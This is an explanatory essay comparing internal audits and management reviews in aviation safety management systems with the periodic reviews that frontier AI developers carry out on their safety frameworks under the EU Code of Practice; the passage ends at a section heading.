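# Internal Audit and Management Review in Aviation Safety Management Compared with Periodic Review of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

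## What safety audits, management reviews and framework reviews are

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation-wide way of finding hazards, controlling risk and checking that the controls work. Most commercial aviation organisations must have one. Two of its regular checks are the internal audit and the management review. In a planned internal audit, people examine the organisation's processes against stated criteria, but do not audit processes they run themselves. In a management review, senior managers judge safety performance and order changes.

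Developers of the most capable AI models now do something that looks similar. Each writes a frontier AI safety framework ("framework" for short), a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from those models, and reviews it periodically. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, some US state laws and the developers' own policies all call for such reviews. In both fields the organisation examines itself, so the value of the exercise depends a good deal on what its reviewers try to find out. An airline or an AI developer can confirm that its staff followed every procedure without learning whether the procedures keep anyone safe.

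### Safety management systems in aviation

Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation contains the international rules for an SMS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, adopted the annex in 2013. The newest text, in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), defines an SMS as a systematic approach to managing safety, including the necessary structures, accountability, policies and procedures. Its purpose is to reduce risks before they result in accidents, according to ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018). Governments must require an SMS from international airlines, the maintenance firms that serve them, the designers and manufacturers of aircraft and engines, air traffic services, certified airports, and flying schools whose training exposes them to operational risk. From 26 November 2026, the requirement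 also covers certified heliports and operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights.

Annex 19 binds governments, and each government writes rules for its own industry. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), the online edition of the US federal regulation, describes an SMS as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach" to managing risk and assuring that risk controls are effective. US airlines must already comply with the regulation. Existing charter and commuter operators, and many aircraft manufacturers, have until 28 May 2027 to comply.

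FAA's *Safety Management System*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, lists the four components of an SMS: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. To illustrate them, suppose an airline learns that baggage vehicles sometimes strike its parked aircraft.

An organisation's safety policy establishes who is responsible for safety problems and for funding their remedies. The American rule requires an "accountable executive", who controls the money and staff and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance, whatever else they delegate. The policy also sets safety objectives, commits resources, and sets out how employees report hazards.

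Safety risk management is the component in which the airline works out what to do. Its staff describe the parking area and its traffic, identify the hazard, estimate how likely and how severe a collision would be, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, they design a risk control, such as a stop line painted some metres from the aircraft. Before painting the line, the airline must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with it in place.

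That judgement is a prediction, and the airline checks whether it was right through safety assurance. The airline monitors whether drivers stop at the line, counts and investigates the collisions that still happen, and takes confidential reports from employees. Audits and the accountable executive's reviews of safety performance are also part of this component. Audits add to the evidence from monitoring and reports, which someone with authority then judges in a review.

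Safety promotion covers training and communication. Drivers need to know that the line exists, and the American rule also requires the airline to explain why it introduced the procedure.

Annex 19 divides the four components into twelve elements, which an organisation may scale to its size. Under the American rule, an operator whose single pilot performs every necessary function is exempt from several duties, including running a confidential reporting system, because the pilot would receive their own reports.

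### Frontier AI safety frameworks and the Code

A framework serves much the same purpose as the documents of an SMS. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a non-profit's unofficial online copy of the Code's commitments, a framework's purpose is to outline the processes and measures by which a developer ensures that the "systemic risks" from its models are acceptable. Systemic risk is the EU's legal term for risks from the most advanced models. Examples in the Society for Computers and Law's notice *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

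The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can serve many purposes. The few providers whose models carry systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the press release the European Commission issued when the Code was published on 10 July. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, later confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for showing compliance.

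The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signing the Code brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. A developer that does not sign still has to obey the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risk, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code. Meta is not on the list. Not every signatory must have a framework, because the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models.

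Adherence to the Code also does not prove compliance with the Act. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can still find that a signatory that follows the Code faithfully has not complied with the Act. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Malta's data protection regulator, reports that the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025 and that the AI Office could enforce them against new models one year later. On that timetable, the enforcement date for new models has already passed.

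Under the first of the chapter's ten commitments, a signatory creates, implements and updates its framework, and notifies the AI Office of it. The public may see less than the AI Office does, because signatories need only publish summarised versions under the Code, and only "as necessary". Before placing a model on the market, the signatory also writes a Model Report for the AI Office on that model's risks and safeguards.

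Much of the rest would be familiar to an airline's safety manager. Signatories identify risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and put safeguards in place, which is roughly what safety risk management covers in an SMS. A commitment on responsibilities, resources and "healthy risk culture" corresponds to safety policy and part of safety promotion. Safety assurance has no commitment of its own, but the first commitment includes reviewing and updating the framework, the third includes monitoring models after release, and the ninth includes tracking serious incidents. The comparison is loose, and the lack of a separate heading need not mean that the Code omits a duty. Still, the American aviation rule puts monitoring, audit, assessment and correction into one subpart, in the order an organisation performs them, and the Code's commitments have no equivalent sequence.

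### Conformity, effectiveness and adequacy

Suppose an office building's rules require a corridor fire door to be inspected every three months. The caretaker looks the door over on schedule and signs a card on the frame, so an auditor who reads the card finds a full set of signatures. But the closing arm has worn, and the door stops a hand's width short of the latch. It would not keep smoke out of the corridor, even though every inspection took place as the rules prescribe.

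Now suppose somebody notices and replaces the arm. The door shuts and will resist a fire for its rated half hour. Meanwhile, the tenant behind it has begun to store lithium batteries, and a fire among those could outlast the door. The door now works as its makers intended, but the people in the corridor still need more protection than it gives.

Checking the signatures on the card tests conformity, which is whether people followed the stated procedures. Checking that the door shuts and holds back fire tests effectiveness, which is whether a risk control reduces the risk it is meant to reduce. Adequacy is whether the whole set of procedures and controls is enough for the risks now present and expected. None of the three guarantees another, so a caretaker who skipped a year of inspections might, with luck, still have a door that closes perfectly.

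Conformity and effectiveness are not wholly independent, though. If the inspection procedure had told the caretaker to open the door and let it swing shut, a full card would have been fairly good evidence that the door closes. How much a finding of conformity shows about effectiveness depends on what the procedure makes people test. An AI framework may itself require tests of safeguards, and checking that the developer ran those tests is worth more than checking that it filed a form, but only if the tests were good.

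Conformity, effectiveness and adequacy also require different evidence. Reviewers can usually settle conformity from records and interviews. To judge effectiveness, they need a test of the control or a record of what happened once it was in use. To judge adequacy, they need both kinds of evidence and a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which evidence alone cannot settle. In both fields, the organisation under review makes that decision first. Under the American rule, it defines a process for determining acceptable risk, and under the Code, signatories specify their own criteria for accepting systemic risk.

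Aviation's rules distinguish these ideas, though not always by these names. The American rule, in eCFR, lists compliance with risk controls as the first aim of a safety performance assessment and the effectiveness of those controls as a separate aim. Two further items, changes in the operating environment and new hazards, concern adequacy. The batteries behind the fire door would count as a new hazard. The required response also depends on the kind of failure. If a control is ineffective or there is a new hazard, the organisation must return to safety risk management, where its staff analyse the system again and may design a different control. The rule does not require this for a failure of compliance alone, although the organisation must still correct the deficiency. FAA shows the same distinction in a flowchart, in which a nonconformance leads to corrective action and an ineffective control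 leads back to the analysis of the system. This is reasonable, because if drivers ignore the stop line, the first step is to get them to stop at it, whereas if they stop at it and still hit aircraft, the line is in the wrong place.

A single audit can assess both the implementation and the effectiveness of risk controls. ICAO recommends that organisations document their hazards and risk controls partly so that internal auditors can check whether the controls "have been implemented and are effective".

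An organisation cannot tell from bad results alone which kind of failure caused them. ICAO makes this point about national safety programmes, the government-level counterpart of an SMS, when it lists reasons why a country might miss a safety target. The actions taken may have been wrong. They may have drifted from their original intent, which the manual calls "practical drift". Risks may have emerged that nobody considered when setting the target. Resources may have gone elsewhere, or the target may never have been realistic. The first three reasons correspond fairly closely to failures of effectiveness, conformity and adequacy, and each needs a different remedy.

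The same manual proposes that assessors of a national programme first check, largely from documents, whether its elements are "present and suitable", and only later assess how well it operates and whether it achieves its objectives. It considers a programme effective only if the outcome produces the desired result "each time". Programmes take several years to mature, so an early assessment can reasonably focus on documents, but a good result at that stage is not evidence about outcomes.

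On the AI side, the periodic framework assessment under Measure 1.3 of the Code covers adequacy and "adherence", the Code's word for conformity. It is less clear whether the assessment also covers effectiveness. Arguably, nobody can judge safeguards adequate without knowing whether they work, so an honest assessment of adequacy would include effectiveness. But an assessment could also check only that each listed risk has a listed safeguard.

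### Operating records and the pace of change

Aviation has long operating records and fairly stable equipment, two differences from AI development that affect what a review can find. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, and manufacturers build many copies of each approved design, so a lesson from one aircraft generally applies to others of its type. An operator that introduces a risk control can track a safety performance indicator, a measured rate or count, to see whether it changes over time. AI developers replace or substantially change their leading models within months. A new model may have abilities the old one lacked, and existing safeguards may not work on it.

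The other difference is that the AI harms of most concern, such as a mass-casualty weapon built with a model's help, are rare or have not occurred, so a developer cannot count them before and after introducing a safeguard.

Fatal airline accidents are rare, as are the catastrophes AI developers worry about, so aviation also counts lesser events. Annex 19 defines an incident as an occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect safety, and the industry has had decades to learn which incidents tend to come before accidents. AI developers can also count lesser events, such as users' attempts to get past a safeguard, and signatories of the Code must monitor their models after release. But developers lack a long history connecting those events to catastrophes.

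Aviation also changes. The extension of SMS duties to remotely piloted aircraft brings in a part of the industry without the airlines' long record. One of the twelve elements in ICAO's annex is the management of change, which requires an organisation to identify changes that could affect its risks and manage their effects. The method therefore does not require decades of data, although it works better with them.

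An AI developer therefore has to get its evidence of effectiveness mostly from deliberate tests, which show how a safeguard performs against the attacks the testers thought to try. The Code's commitment on risk analysis reflects this by including model evaluations and risk modelling alongside monitoring after release. Judgements of adequacy also go out of date sooner for AI developers than for airlines. An airline that reviews its risk controls once a year will usually have much the same fleet as the year before, while an AI developer on the same schedule may find that its customers no longer use the model it last reviewed.

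## How an internal safety audit works in aviation

An internal audit is one of the deliberate tests an airline can run, but what it can reveal depends on choices its planners make before an auditor visits anything. ICAO's *Audit Techniques* (2024), a set of training slides, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far that evidence meets the "audit criteria". If those criteria require only that a procedure exists and that staff have signed for it, even a competent auditor will learn only whether those two requirements are met.

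### From the audit programme to a closed finding

Suppose the airline with the painted stop line, which keeps baggage vehicles away from parked aircraft, has now used it for a year at thirty airports. It cannot examine all thirty closely every year, so its audit programme sets out what to audit, where and how often. According to ICAO's manual, planners should consider how critical each process is to safety, what earlier audits and assessments found, and which risk controls the airline has introduced. An airport with three vehicle strikes last winter would therefore get a visit before an airport with none. A fixed calendar alone would give both airports the same attention, but airlines often keep a minimum cycle so that no area goes unaudited for long.

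The auditor then needs a scope and criteria. The scope might be ground handling at one airport over the past six months. The criteria might come from aviation law, the airline's own manuals, or the risk controls from its safety risk management. ICAO regards most aviation regulations as generic risk controls set by the state, so it treats checking compliance as a principal part of safety assurance. This view has some merit, since many regulations exist because of past accidents. But an auditor who took criteria only from the regulations might never check the stop line, which the airline devised for its own problem.

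The auditor then gathers evidence, and might read drivers' training records and collision reports, interview drivers, and stand beside the aircraft to watch vehicles arrive. Interviews can correct what the documents suggest, for example by showing that nobody has read a policy posted on every noticeboard. North Macedonia CAA's *Management System audit checklist* (2026), which that country's aviation regulator uses for flight operators, has the inspector check that staff and contractors can see or reach the safety policy, and interview staff about how much of it they know and whether they find it understandable.

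Auditors rarely read every record, and a small sample can easily miss defects. Suppose 5% of a large file of training records are defective, and the auditor draws 20 at random. The chance that none of the 20 is defective is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record, the auditor would need to draw about 59. These figures assume a random draw, and a sample chosen by the local manager would be much weaker evidence.

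Observation has a different weakness because drivers can see the auditor. Someone who usually rolls over the line will probably stop at it when watched, so a short visit tends to overstate conformity. Airlines partly address this problem in the cockpit with Line Operations Safety Audits, one of the programmes to which the FAA refers its inspectors. Trained observers join ordinary flights and record how crews handle threats and errors, under a promise that nobody will use the notes to punish the crew. The promise reduces the incentive to perform for the observer but presumably does not remove it.

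Suppose the auditor watches 40 vehicles and 7 cross the line. At two parking stands, the paint has almost worn away. The airline's manual requires vehicles to stop at a visible line, so the auditor has a finding. The usual next step is to grade it, so that the most serious findings get the quickest response. European aviation authorities use two levels when auditing airlines: level 1 for a significant non-compliance that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight, and level 2 for a non-compliance that could do so. An airline may use this scale or write its own. The grade should reflect the risk, so a worn line where vehicles have already hit aircraft should be graded higher than a missing signature on a training form, even if each breaches only one sentence of the manual.

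If the auditor and the local manager keep asking why beyond the obvious explanation of careless drivers, they might learn that snow ploughs scrape the paint off each winter and that no department has the job of repainting it. The FAA distinguishes a root cause from a causal factor, whose removal may improve matters but is not certain to prevent a recurrence. Reprimanding seven drivers would address a causal factor at best. A finding often has several causes, and where people stop asking depends partly on their judgement and probably also on what they have the authority to change.

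Repainting the two worn lines would fix only those lines. The FAA defines corrective action as action directed at the cause or effects of a problem to keep it from recurring. Here, that might mean giving one manager a repainting budget and a monthly inspection to carry out. Checking whether ploughs also scrape the lines at the other snowy airports would be preventive action, which deals with problems that have not yet appeared. ICAO also wants the analysis of causes to feed back into safety risk management, which makes sense here because a painted line may be the wrong control for an airport with heavy snow.

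Finally, someone must decide when to close the finding. The local manager might send a plan, a photograph of fresh paint, or figures showing that vehicles now stop and strikes have fallen. ICAO asks internal audits to track progress in closing earlier non-compliances and to tell senior management whether corrective actions were effective, so a plan or a photograph should not be enough. Only the figures show that the action worked, and they take time to collect. If the airline repaints in April, it cannot know until the following winter whether the new arrangement withstands snow ploughing. A reasonable compromise is to record the action as complete in April and leave the finding open for a later check.

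The American rule requires operators to keep the outputs of their safety assurance processes for at least five years, according to eCFR, so the next auditor can check whether an old finding has come back. A repeat finding is easy to gather and is fairly good evidence that the earlier corrective action missed the cause.

### What auditors ask about compliance and effectiveness

The manual's guidance on internal audit gives separate questions for compliance and effectiveness. To determine compliance, ICAO suggests asking whether a procedure exists, is documented, meets requirements and is used, whether everyone affected follows it consistently, whether it produces the outputs it should, and whether staff have documented and implemented any changes to it. Auditors cannot answer some of these questions from documents alone, because the text of a procedure does not show whether everyone follows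 it.

To assess effectiveness, the manual suggests asking whether users understand the procedure, whether it consistently achieves its purpose, whether its results are what the "customer" wanted, whether anyone reviews it regularly, whether changes to it trigger a risk assessment, and whether improvements have brought the expected benefits. An auditor could answer the questions about regular review and risk assessment from minutes and completed forms, but these would show only that the organisation maintains the procedure, not that the procedure reduces risk. The questions about purpose and benefits require evidence of results, which for the stop line would be the collision figures.

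An audit team could therefore answer most of the effectiveness questions honestly and still know little about whether the risk controls work. This is a weakness of the list more than of the manual, which says elsewhere that verifying safety performance and validating risk controls requires both internal audits and safety performance indicators. The manual also says that risk controls do not always achieve the intended results, and that checking them can lead an organisation to choose a different control.

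### Auditing, evaluations and compliance monitoring

The American rule lists "auditing" and "evaluations" separately among the ways an operator must acquire safety data. Section 5.71(a)(3) of the eCFR requires auditing of "operational processes and systems", while section 5.71(a)(4) requires evaluations of "the SMS and operational processes and systems". The rule's definitions include neither word.

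The only difference in the text is that evaluations must cover the SMS itself. An audit of ground handling would examine what drivers and supervisors do, while an evaluation might examine whether the airline's hazard reporting picked up the worn lines and, if it did, why nobody acted. There is some overlap, since both paragraphs cover operational processes. One common reading follows an older tradition of internal evaluation programmes at airlines, in which departments audit their own processes in detail and a more independent group evaluates how well the whole arrangement performs. On that reading, auditing focuses more on conformity, and evaluation focuses more on effectiveness and adequacy. This division of labour is sensible, but the text does not require it. An operator could satisfy both paragraphs with one team and one programme, provided the programme covered the SMS.

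The same section requires monitoring, incident investigations and confidential reports. It also requires the operator to investigate reports of possible non-compliance, including non-compliance with its own risk controls, and hazard notifications from outside the organisation. The operator must then analyse the information it collects. An American audit therefore does not have to establish effectiveness by itself, because it is only part of the evidence for the safety performance assessment, which must consider effectiveness.

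European rules divide the work differently. The EU's regulation on air operations, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helps to develop and oversee, requires an airline's management system to include a compliance monitoring function, which checks whether the organisation meets the relevant requirements. It must report findings to the accountable manager, the European counterpart of the accountable executive, so that corrective action follows. The regulation covers effectiveness in a separate element on hazards and risks, which requires the airline to mitigate risks and verify that its actions work.

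A European compliance audit therefore needs to check only conformity, as long as someone else at the airline verifies that the risk controls work. That verification may get less attention than compliance, because it is one of many duties within risk management, while the compliance programme has a calendar, a manager and a list of open findings. An airline can avoid this by having compliance auditors and safety staff plan their work together, but the American list has the advantage of placing audit results and operating data side by side from the start.

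### The wording of Annex 19

The relevant international text is element 3.1 in Appendix 2 of Annex 19, which covers safety performance measurement and monitoring. Amendment 2 rewrites this element, effective 26 November 2026. The ICAO letter announcing the amendment prints deleted and inserted words together, so readers can easily mistake the old requirement for part of the new one.

In its 2018 Safety Management Manual, ICAO paraphrases the old sentence, which required a service provider to develop and maintain means to verify its safety performance and validate the effectiveness of its risk controls. The amended text requires the provider to establish means to "measure and monitor the safety performance of the organization", do the same for "the progress towards achieving its safety objectives", and "validate the effectiveness of safety risk controls". The amendment therefore keeps the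 requirement on effectiveness, now on its own line, and adds an explicit requirement to track progress towards objectives.

A note beneath the requirement mentions internal audit. The older version described an internal audit process as one means to monitor compliance with safety regulations and to assess the effectiveness of risk controls and the SMS. In the ICAO letter the word "validate" now stands directly after "assess", presumably as its replacement. It is uncertain whether the phrase about monitoring compliance survives, but on either reading the note names internal audit as one means of validating the effectiveness of risk controls. (The bookseller Dandy Booksellers lists a third edition of the annex, dated November 2025, which would be the place to check a clean text.)

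Notes in ICAO's annexes explain the standards and are not part of them, so the binding text requires some means of validating risk controls, but not necessarily an audit. Even in the note, an audit is only "one means" of doing this. The note also includes a pointer to guidance on safety performance indicators and "qualitative means", which suggests that an organisation without useful counts may rely on structured judgement instead.

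ICAO has not yet updated that guidance. Its website still offered the fourth edition of the Safety Management Manual, Doc 9859, in late July 2026, and the August supplement to its *Products and Services Catalogue* (2026) lists no fifth edition among the new publications. Web Manuals, a company that sells document software to airlines, expects a revised manual to accompany the amendment. Until it appears, auditors looking up how to validate a risk control have a manual written for the earlier wording.

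### Present, suitable, operating, effective

Regulators have their own way of distinguishing how an SMS is documented from how it performs. The *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019) comes from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), in which aviation authorities develop common guidance. Inspectors use it to judge whether each feature of an SMS, such as the hazard reporting scheme, is present, suitable, operating or effective.

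| Grade | What the inspector needs to see | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The feature appears in the organisation's SMS documents | Conformity, on paper |
| Suitable | It fits the organisation's size, complexity and risks | Adequacy, as far as the design shows it |
| Operating | Staff use it and it produces outputs | Conformity, in practice |
| Effective | It achieves the intended result | Effectiveness |

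The match is only approximate, because the scale mostly grades the processes of safety management, whereas effectiveness in this comparison concerns risk controls. For example, employees might trust a hazard reporting scheme and send in useful reports, including several about vehicles crossing the stop line. An inspector could fairly give the scheme the top grade even though the stop line itself was failing. The grade would therefore not prove that aircraft are safe from baggage vehicles.

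Adequacy also has no grade of its own. "Suitable" comes closest, but it applies to one feature at a time, and features that are each suitable can still leave a risk uncovered. The grade can also become out of date. SM ICG advises regulators that significant changes at an organisation may require them to review an earlier evaluation, and that changes to its approval may require them to reassess suitability. For example, a reporting scheme that suited an airline with ten aircraft may not suit it after a merger.

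National authorities use the scale alongside ordinary compliance checks. North Macedonia CAA's form has boxes for the four grades and for compliance and non-compliance, so one inspection can record both. Oman CAA's *SMS Assessment- Evaluation* (2024) treats the overall effectiveness of an SMS as a function of both compliance and performance. SM ICG notes that regulators can also use routine compliance audits to help judge how effective an SMS is. If government inspectors keep finding ordinary breaches that the airline's own auditors missed, the internal audit process is not effective, even if it is well documented.

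Regulators will probably need such scales more often. ICAO previously only recommended that states periodically review each service provider's safety performance. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), a presentation to a regional safety meeting, shows that states must now have mechanisms to assess providers' safety management systems periodically and to monitor their safety performance.

### A go-around policy on paper and in flight

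Airlines want an aircraft to be stable by a set height above the runway, commonly 1,000 feet. A stable aircraft is on the correct path and near the correct speed, with its wheels and flaps in the landing position. If it is not stable by that height, the usual policy requires the pilots to go around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. Landing from an unstable approach raises the risk of touching down too hard or running off the end of the runway.

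The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that researches aviation safety, studied how well pilots follow such policies. Its *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reported that only about 3% of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. In nearly all the others, the pilots continued and landed.

If an airline's pilots flew 10,000 approaches in a year and 400 were unstable, then at the Foundation's rate they would go around on 12 of those and land from the other 388.

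Suppose an auditor works from records. The operations manual has a clear go-around policy that meets the regulator's requirements. Training records show that every pilot has practised the manoeuvre in the simulator within the required period. Pilots have acknowledged the latest revision of the manual, and the instructors are qualified. The auditor's report is accurate and contains no findings.

Flight data gives a different result. Airliners record their speed, height, position and flap setting throughout a flight, and many airlines routinely analyse these recordings, in the United States under a programme called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Software can compare each approach with the stability criteria at 1,000 feet, flag the ones that fail, and check what the aircraft did next. The analyst reports that pilots broke the policy in 388 of 400 cases.

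On the regulators' scale, the policy is present, and it looks suitable in the manual. The training is operating, but the policy is hardly operating as a risk control. Pilots ignore it 97% of the time, so it cannot be reducing much risk.

The flight data shows a failure of conformity as well as effectiveness, because the pilots did not follow the procedure. The auditor verified only that the airline had followed its rules for writing the policy and training people in it. The training file could not show whether everyone follows the procedure consistently, which is the manual's compliance question. A proper audit of conformity would have found that the pilots did not.

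The data also does not show how well the policy would work if pilots obeyed it. Go-arounds carry their own risks, including loss of control and conflicts with other traffic, and pilots rarely fly them. If pilots obeyed the policy, they would fly 388 more go-arounds a year at this airline. The extra risk might well be worth accepting, but somebody has to estimate it, and neither the auditor's file nor the count of violations contains that estimate.

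The pilots who made the 388 landings did not follow procedure, so FAA's guidance seems to recommend that the airline take corrective action, such as retraining them. But these pilots have already had the training, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them misunderstood it.

The Foundation's research suggests a different explanation. Many pilots and managers regarded the stability criteria as unrealistic, and managers did little about violations, so landing anyway had become normal. Since most such landings end without incident, experience also seems to convince pilots that continuing is safe. If that is the cause, the criteria may need to change, which is a job for safety risk management. The fault may well lie with individuals or their training when only a few people ignore a control, but when nearly everybody does, the non-compliance is evidence that the organisation designed the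 control badly or never really meant to enforce it. The choice between corrective action and a return to safety risk management is a useful starting point, but an airline that made it before looking for a cause would probably choose wrongly here.

The choice of indicator also matters. The airline might already track the percentage of approaches that are unstable and feel reassured when it falls from 5% to 4%, but that figure doesn't measure what pilots do next. ICAO advises choosing indicators that show effective control of the biggest risks, which here would include the share of unstable approaches that end in a go-around. It also warns that poorly implemented targets can lead people to focus on the target instead of its purpose. A manager under pressure to raise the go-around rate could loosen the definition of a stable approach so that some of the approaches pilots continued to a landing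 no longer counted as unstable.

### Audits that mostly find paperwork

An auditor may check only the go-around training file because training files are easy to obtain and judge, and nobody can dispute a missing signature, rather than out of laziness. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae have studied the consequences of this tendency in workplace safety audits generally, not in airlines specifically.

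*Audit Masquerade* (2024) examined whether the corrective actions that came out of safety audits would remove or control a physical hazard, change how people work, or update a form, plan or register. The actions overwhelmingly concerned paperwork and seldom dealt with serious hazards directly. The paper attributes this to the comfort such audits give an organisation. It argues that managers see auditors raising findings and departments closing them, and mistake this activity for control of the danger. *How Audits Fail According to Accident Investigations* (2024), by the same researchers, analysed what investigators of major accidents wrote about earlier audits.

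Classifying corrective actions shows what auditors asked organisations to change, but not what would have happened without the audits. Audit reports may also omit some hazards because a supervisor fixed them when the audit was announced. Accident investigations cover only organisations where something went badly wrong, and weaknesses in the audits are easier to see after an accident. I don't expect audits at airlines without accidents to be entirely different, but accident reports cannot show whether they are.

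A document can be a risk control. Pilots fly by checklists, and mechanics work from task cards that specify which bolts to tighten and how far. If an auditor finds a wrong figure on a task card, correcting the card might prevent an accident. ICAO says that internal audits focus mainly on the policies, processes and procedures that provide the risk controls, so aviation auditors are likely to produce many findings about documents. A large number of such findings doesn't by itself mean that an audit was trivial.

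This reply seems right to me, but it covers only some of the paperwork. It helps to ask whether anyone would work differently if the document were wrong. A mechanic with a faulty task card would tighten the bolt incorrectly, but if the signature page at the back of the safety manual were out of date, probably nobody would do anything differently. Hutchinson and his colleagues' criticism applies fully to findings about the signature page.

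Defenders of auditing also blame the way organisations design their audits, and the go-around example supports them. An auditor could start with the risk of landing from an unstable approach, identify the controls meant to reduce it, and ask for the flight data before opening the training file. The audit would still have criteria, a sample and graded findings, and its main finding would concern 388 landings.

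Better audit design still has to overcome awkward incentives. Organisations commonly measure their audit programmes by the number of audits completed and the share of findings closed on time. A finding about a form takes an afternoon to close, while a finding that the go-around policy does not work might take a year, involve the pilots' union and senior management, and stay on the overdue list throughout. An audit manager judged by that list has a reason to prefer findings about forms, even without intending to hide a danger. ICAO's warning about safety performance targets seems to apply equally to audit targets.

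Not every operator can use flight data as the airline does. A small charter company's aircraft may record little, and it may fly too few approaches for a yearly rate to mean much. Its auditors would have to rely more on observation, pilots' confidential reports and perhaps pooled data from similar companies, which ICAO suggests for organisations with limited data of their own. The company could reasonably conclude that its policy needs attention after 10 unstable approaches in a year and no go-arounds, but it would learn very little about whether the policy works from one unstable approach and one go-around.

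## How management review turns findings into changes

An auditor who finds that pilots ignore the go-around policy cannot rewrite the policy, pay for more simulator time or make the chief pilot enforce it. In management review, the airline presents the evidence to people who have the money and authority to make those changes. They can also compare audit findings, flight data and employees' reports, which no single audit covers together. The results from each may look tolerable alone and still point to the same weakness.

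The term "management review" comes from quality management. Clause 9.3 of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management systems, requires top management to review the organisation's system "at planned intervals" to ensure that it remains suitable, adequate and effective. In the 2015 edition, the first input listed is the status of actions from previous reviews. Managers must also consider audit results, nonconformities, the adequacy of resources and whether earlier actions on risks worked. They must then decide on improvements, resources and changes to the system, and record those decisions. Management review in aviation has much the same design but covers safety instead of quality.

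### Who attends and what reaches them

In the manual, ICAO calls the highest-level safety committee a safety review board. The accountable executive and senior managers sit on it, and the safety manager attends as an adviser. This keeps decisions with the people who run the operation, so they cannot easily treat safety as another department's problem. But these managers also help decide what to do about findings from their own departments. ICAO tells organisations to avoid conflicts between safety responsibilities and other duties, but this one is hard to remove because a board without the heads of flight operations and maintenance could not commit either department to changes.

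The arrangement varies with the airline's size. *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the FAA's explanation of its original rule for airlines, describes what companies did in a pilot project. At large airlines, each division typically had a review committee under its most senior manager, with a working group of safety staff below it. Most large airlines also had a corporate committee of division heads and top executives above the division committees. Medium-sized airlines put most of the supporting work under a director of safety. The FAA suggested that small airlines might convene a committee only when they needed one. A third of the 90 airlines then covered by the rule had ten or fewer aeroplanes, so a standing hierarchy of committees would have made little sense for many of them.

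At a large airline, a finding may pass through two groups before the chief executive hears of it. Each group can usefully settle minor matters but can also play down serious ones. The accountable executive is not usually involved in daily operations, as ICAO acknowledges, and depends heavily on what the safety manager and division heads choose to present.

The papers for a meeting usually include audit findings, safety performance indicators, employees' reports, incident investigations, and planned changes such as a new aircraft type. They should also include audits by regulators or customers. ICAO also wants decision-makers to see the known deficiencies in the data, and a chart that omits them could mislead the board. A rise in reported hazards might mean that the operation has become more dangerous, or that employees have begun to trust the reporting system. A fall might mean only that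 people are reporting less for a while after a change in working practices.

The board then decides where to spend money, which risks to accept and what to change. Managers below it may accept risks up to a set level and must pass larger ones up. Under ICAO's guidance, the accountable executive cannot delegate setting acceptable risk limits or resourcing the necessary controls, and has the authority to stop an operation. The FAA warns its inspectors that an operator may not use its SMS to replace or delay compliance with other regulations, so the board cannot choose to ignore a legal requirement because it judges the risk to be small.

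Groups of managers and front-line employees, which ICAO calls safety action groups, usually carry out the decisions. The safety manager monitors the corrective actions and evaluates their results, and the board checks whether people acted in time. The evaluation matters more than the completion date because an action can be completed on time without fixing the underlying problem.

### What the American rule requires

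Section 5.73 of the American rule (eCFR) requires an operator to assess its safety performance against its safety objectives. These assessments must include reviews by the accountable executive. The operator must ensure compliance with its risk controls, evaluate how effective they are, look for changes and new hazards, and evaluate how the SMS itself performs.

An executive who sees only training completion and audit closure rates has evidence of compliance but very little of effectiveness. The wording lets the operator decide what counts as evidence of effectiveness, but the operator can hardly argue that considering effectiveness was optional.

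When an assessment finds an ineffective control or a new hazard, the organization must return to safety risk management, so managers cannot simply devise a remedy in the meeting and order it that day. Section 5.75 then requires processes to correct the deficiencies that the assessments identify. It sets no deadline and does not require the correction to succeed. However, the next assessment must also evaluate the new control, so a failed correction should come back to the board.

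The FAA's rule requires the accountable executive to "regularly review" safety performance and direct the actions necessary to address substandard performance, but it sets no interval, so the timing depends on the operator. This looks deliberate, since the same rule requires certain manufacturers to send the FAA a summary of employees' confidential reports every six months. The FAA describes the rule as performance-based, meaning that it defines an outcome and lets each organisation choose the method. A charter company with four aircraft and an airline with four hundred probably need different schedules. However, an inspector would struggle to show that an executive who reviews performance every eighteen months has broken the rule, even if the operation has changed a great deal in between.

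Management review can also miss problems when the objectives are poorly chosen. The FAA says that some organisations have set objectives too simple to measure safety performance, and it considers "zero accidents" of limited value. A small airline would meet that objective almost every year, whatever the state of its risk controls. Its executive could find performance satisfactory at every monthly review and learn nothing about the stop line or the go-around policy.

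### An alert level worked through

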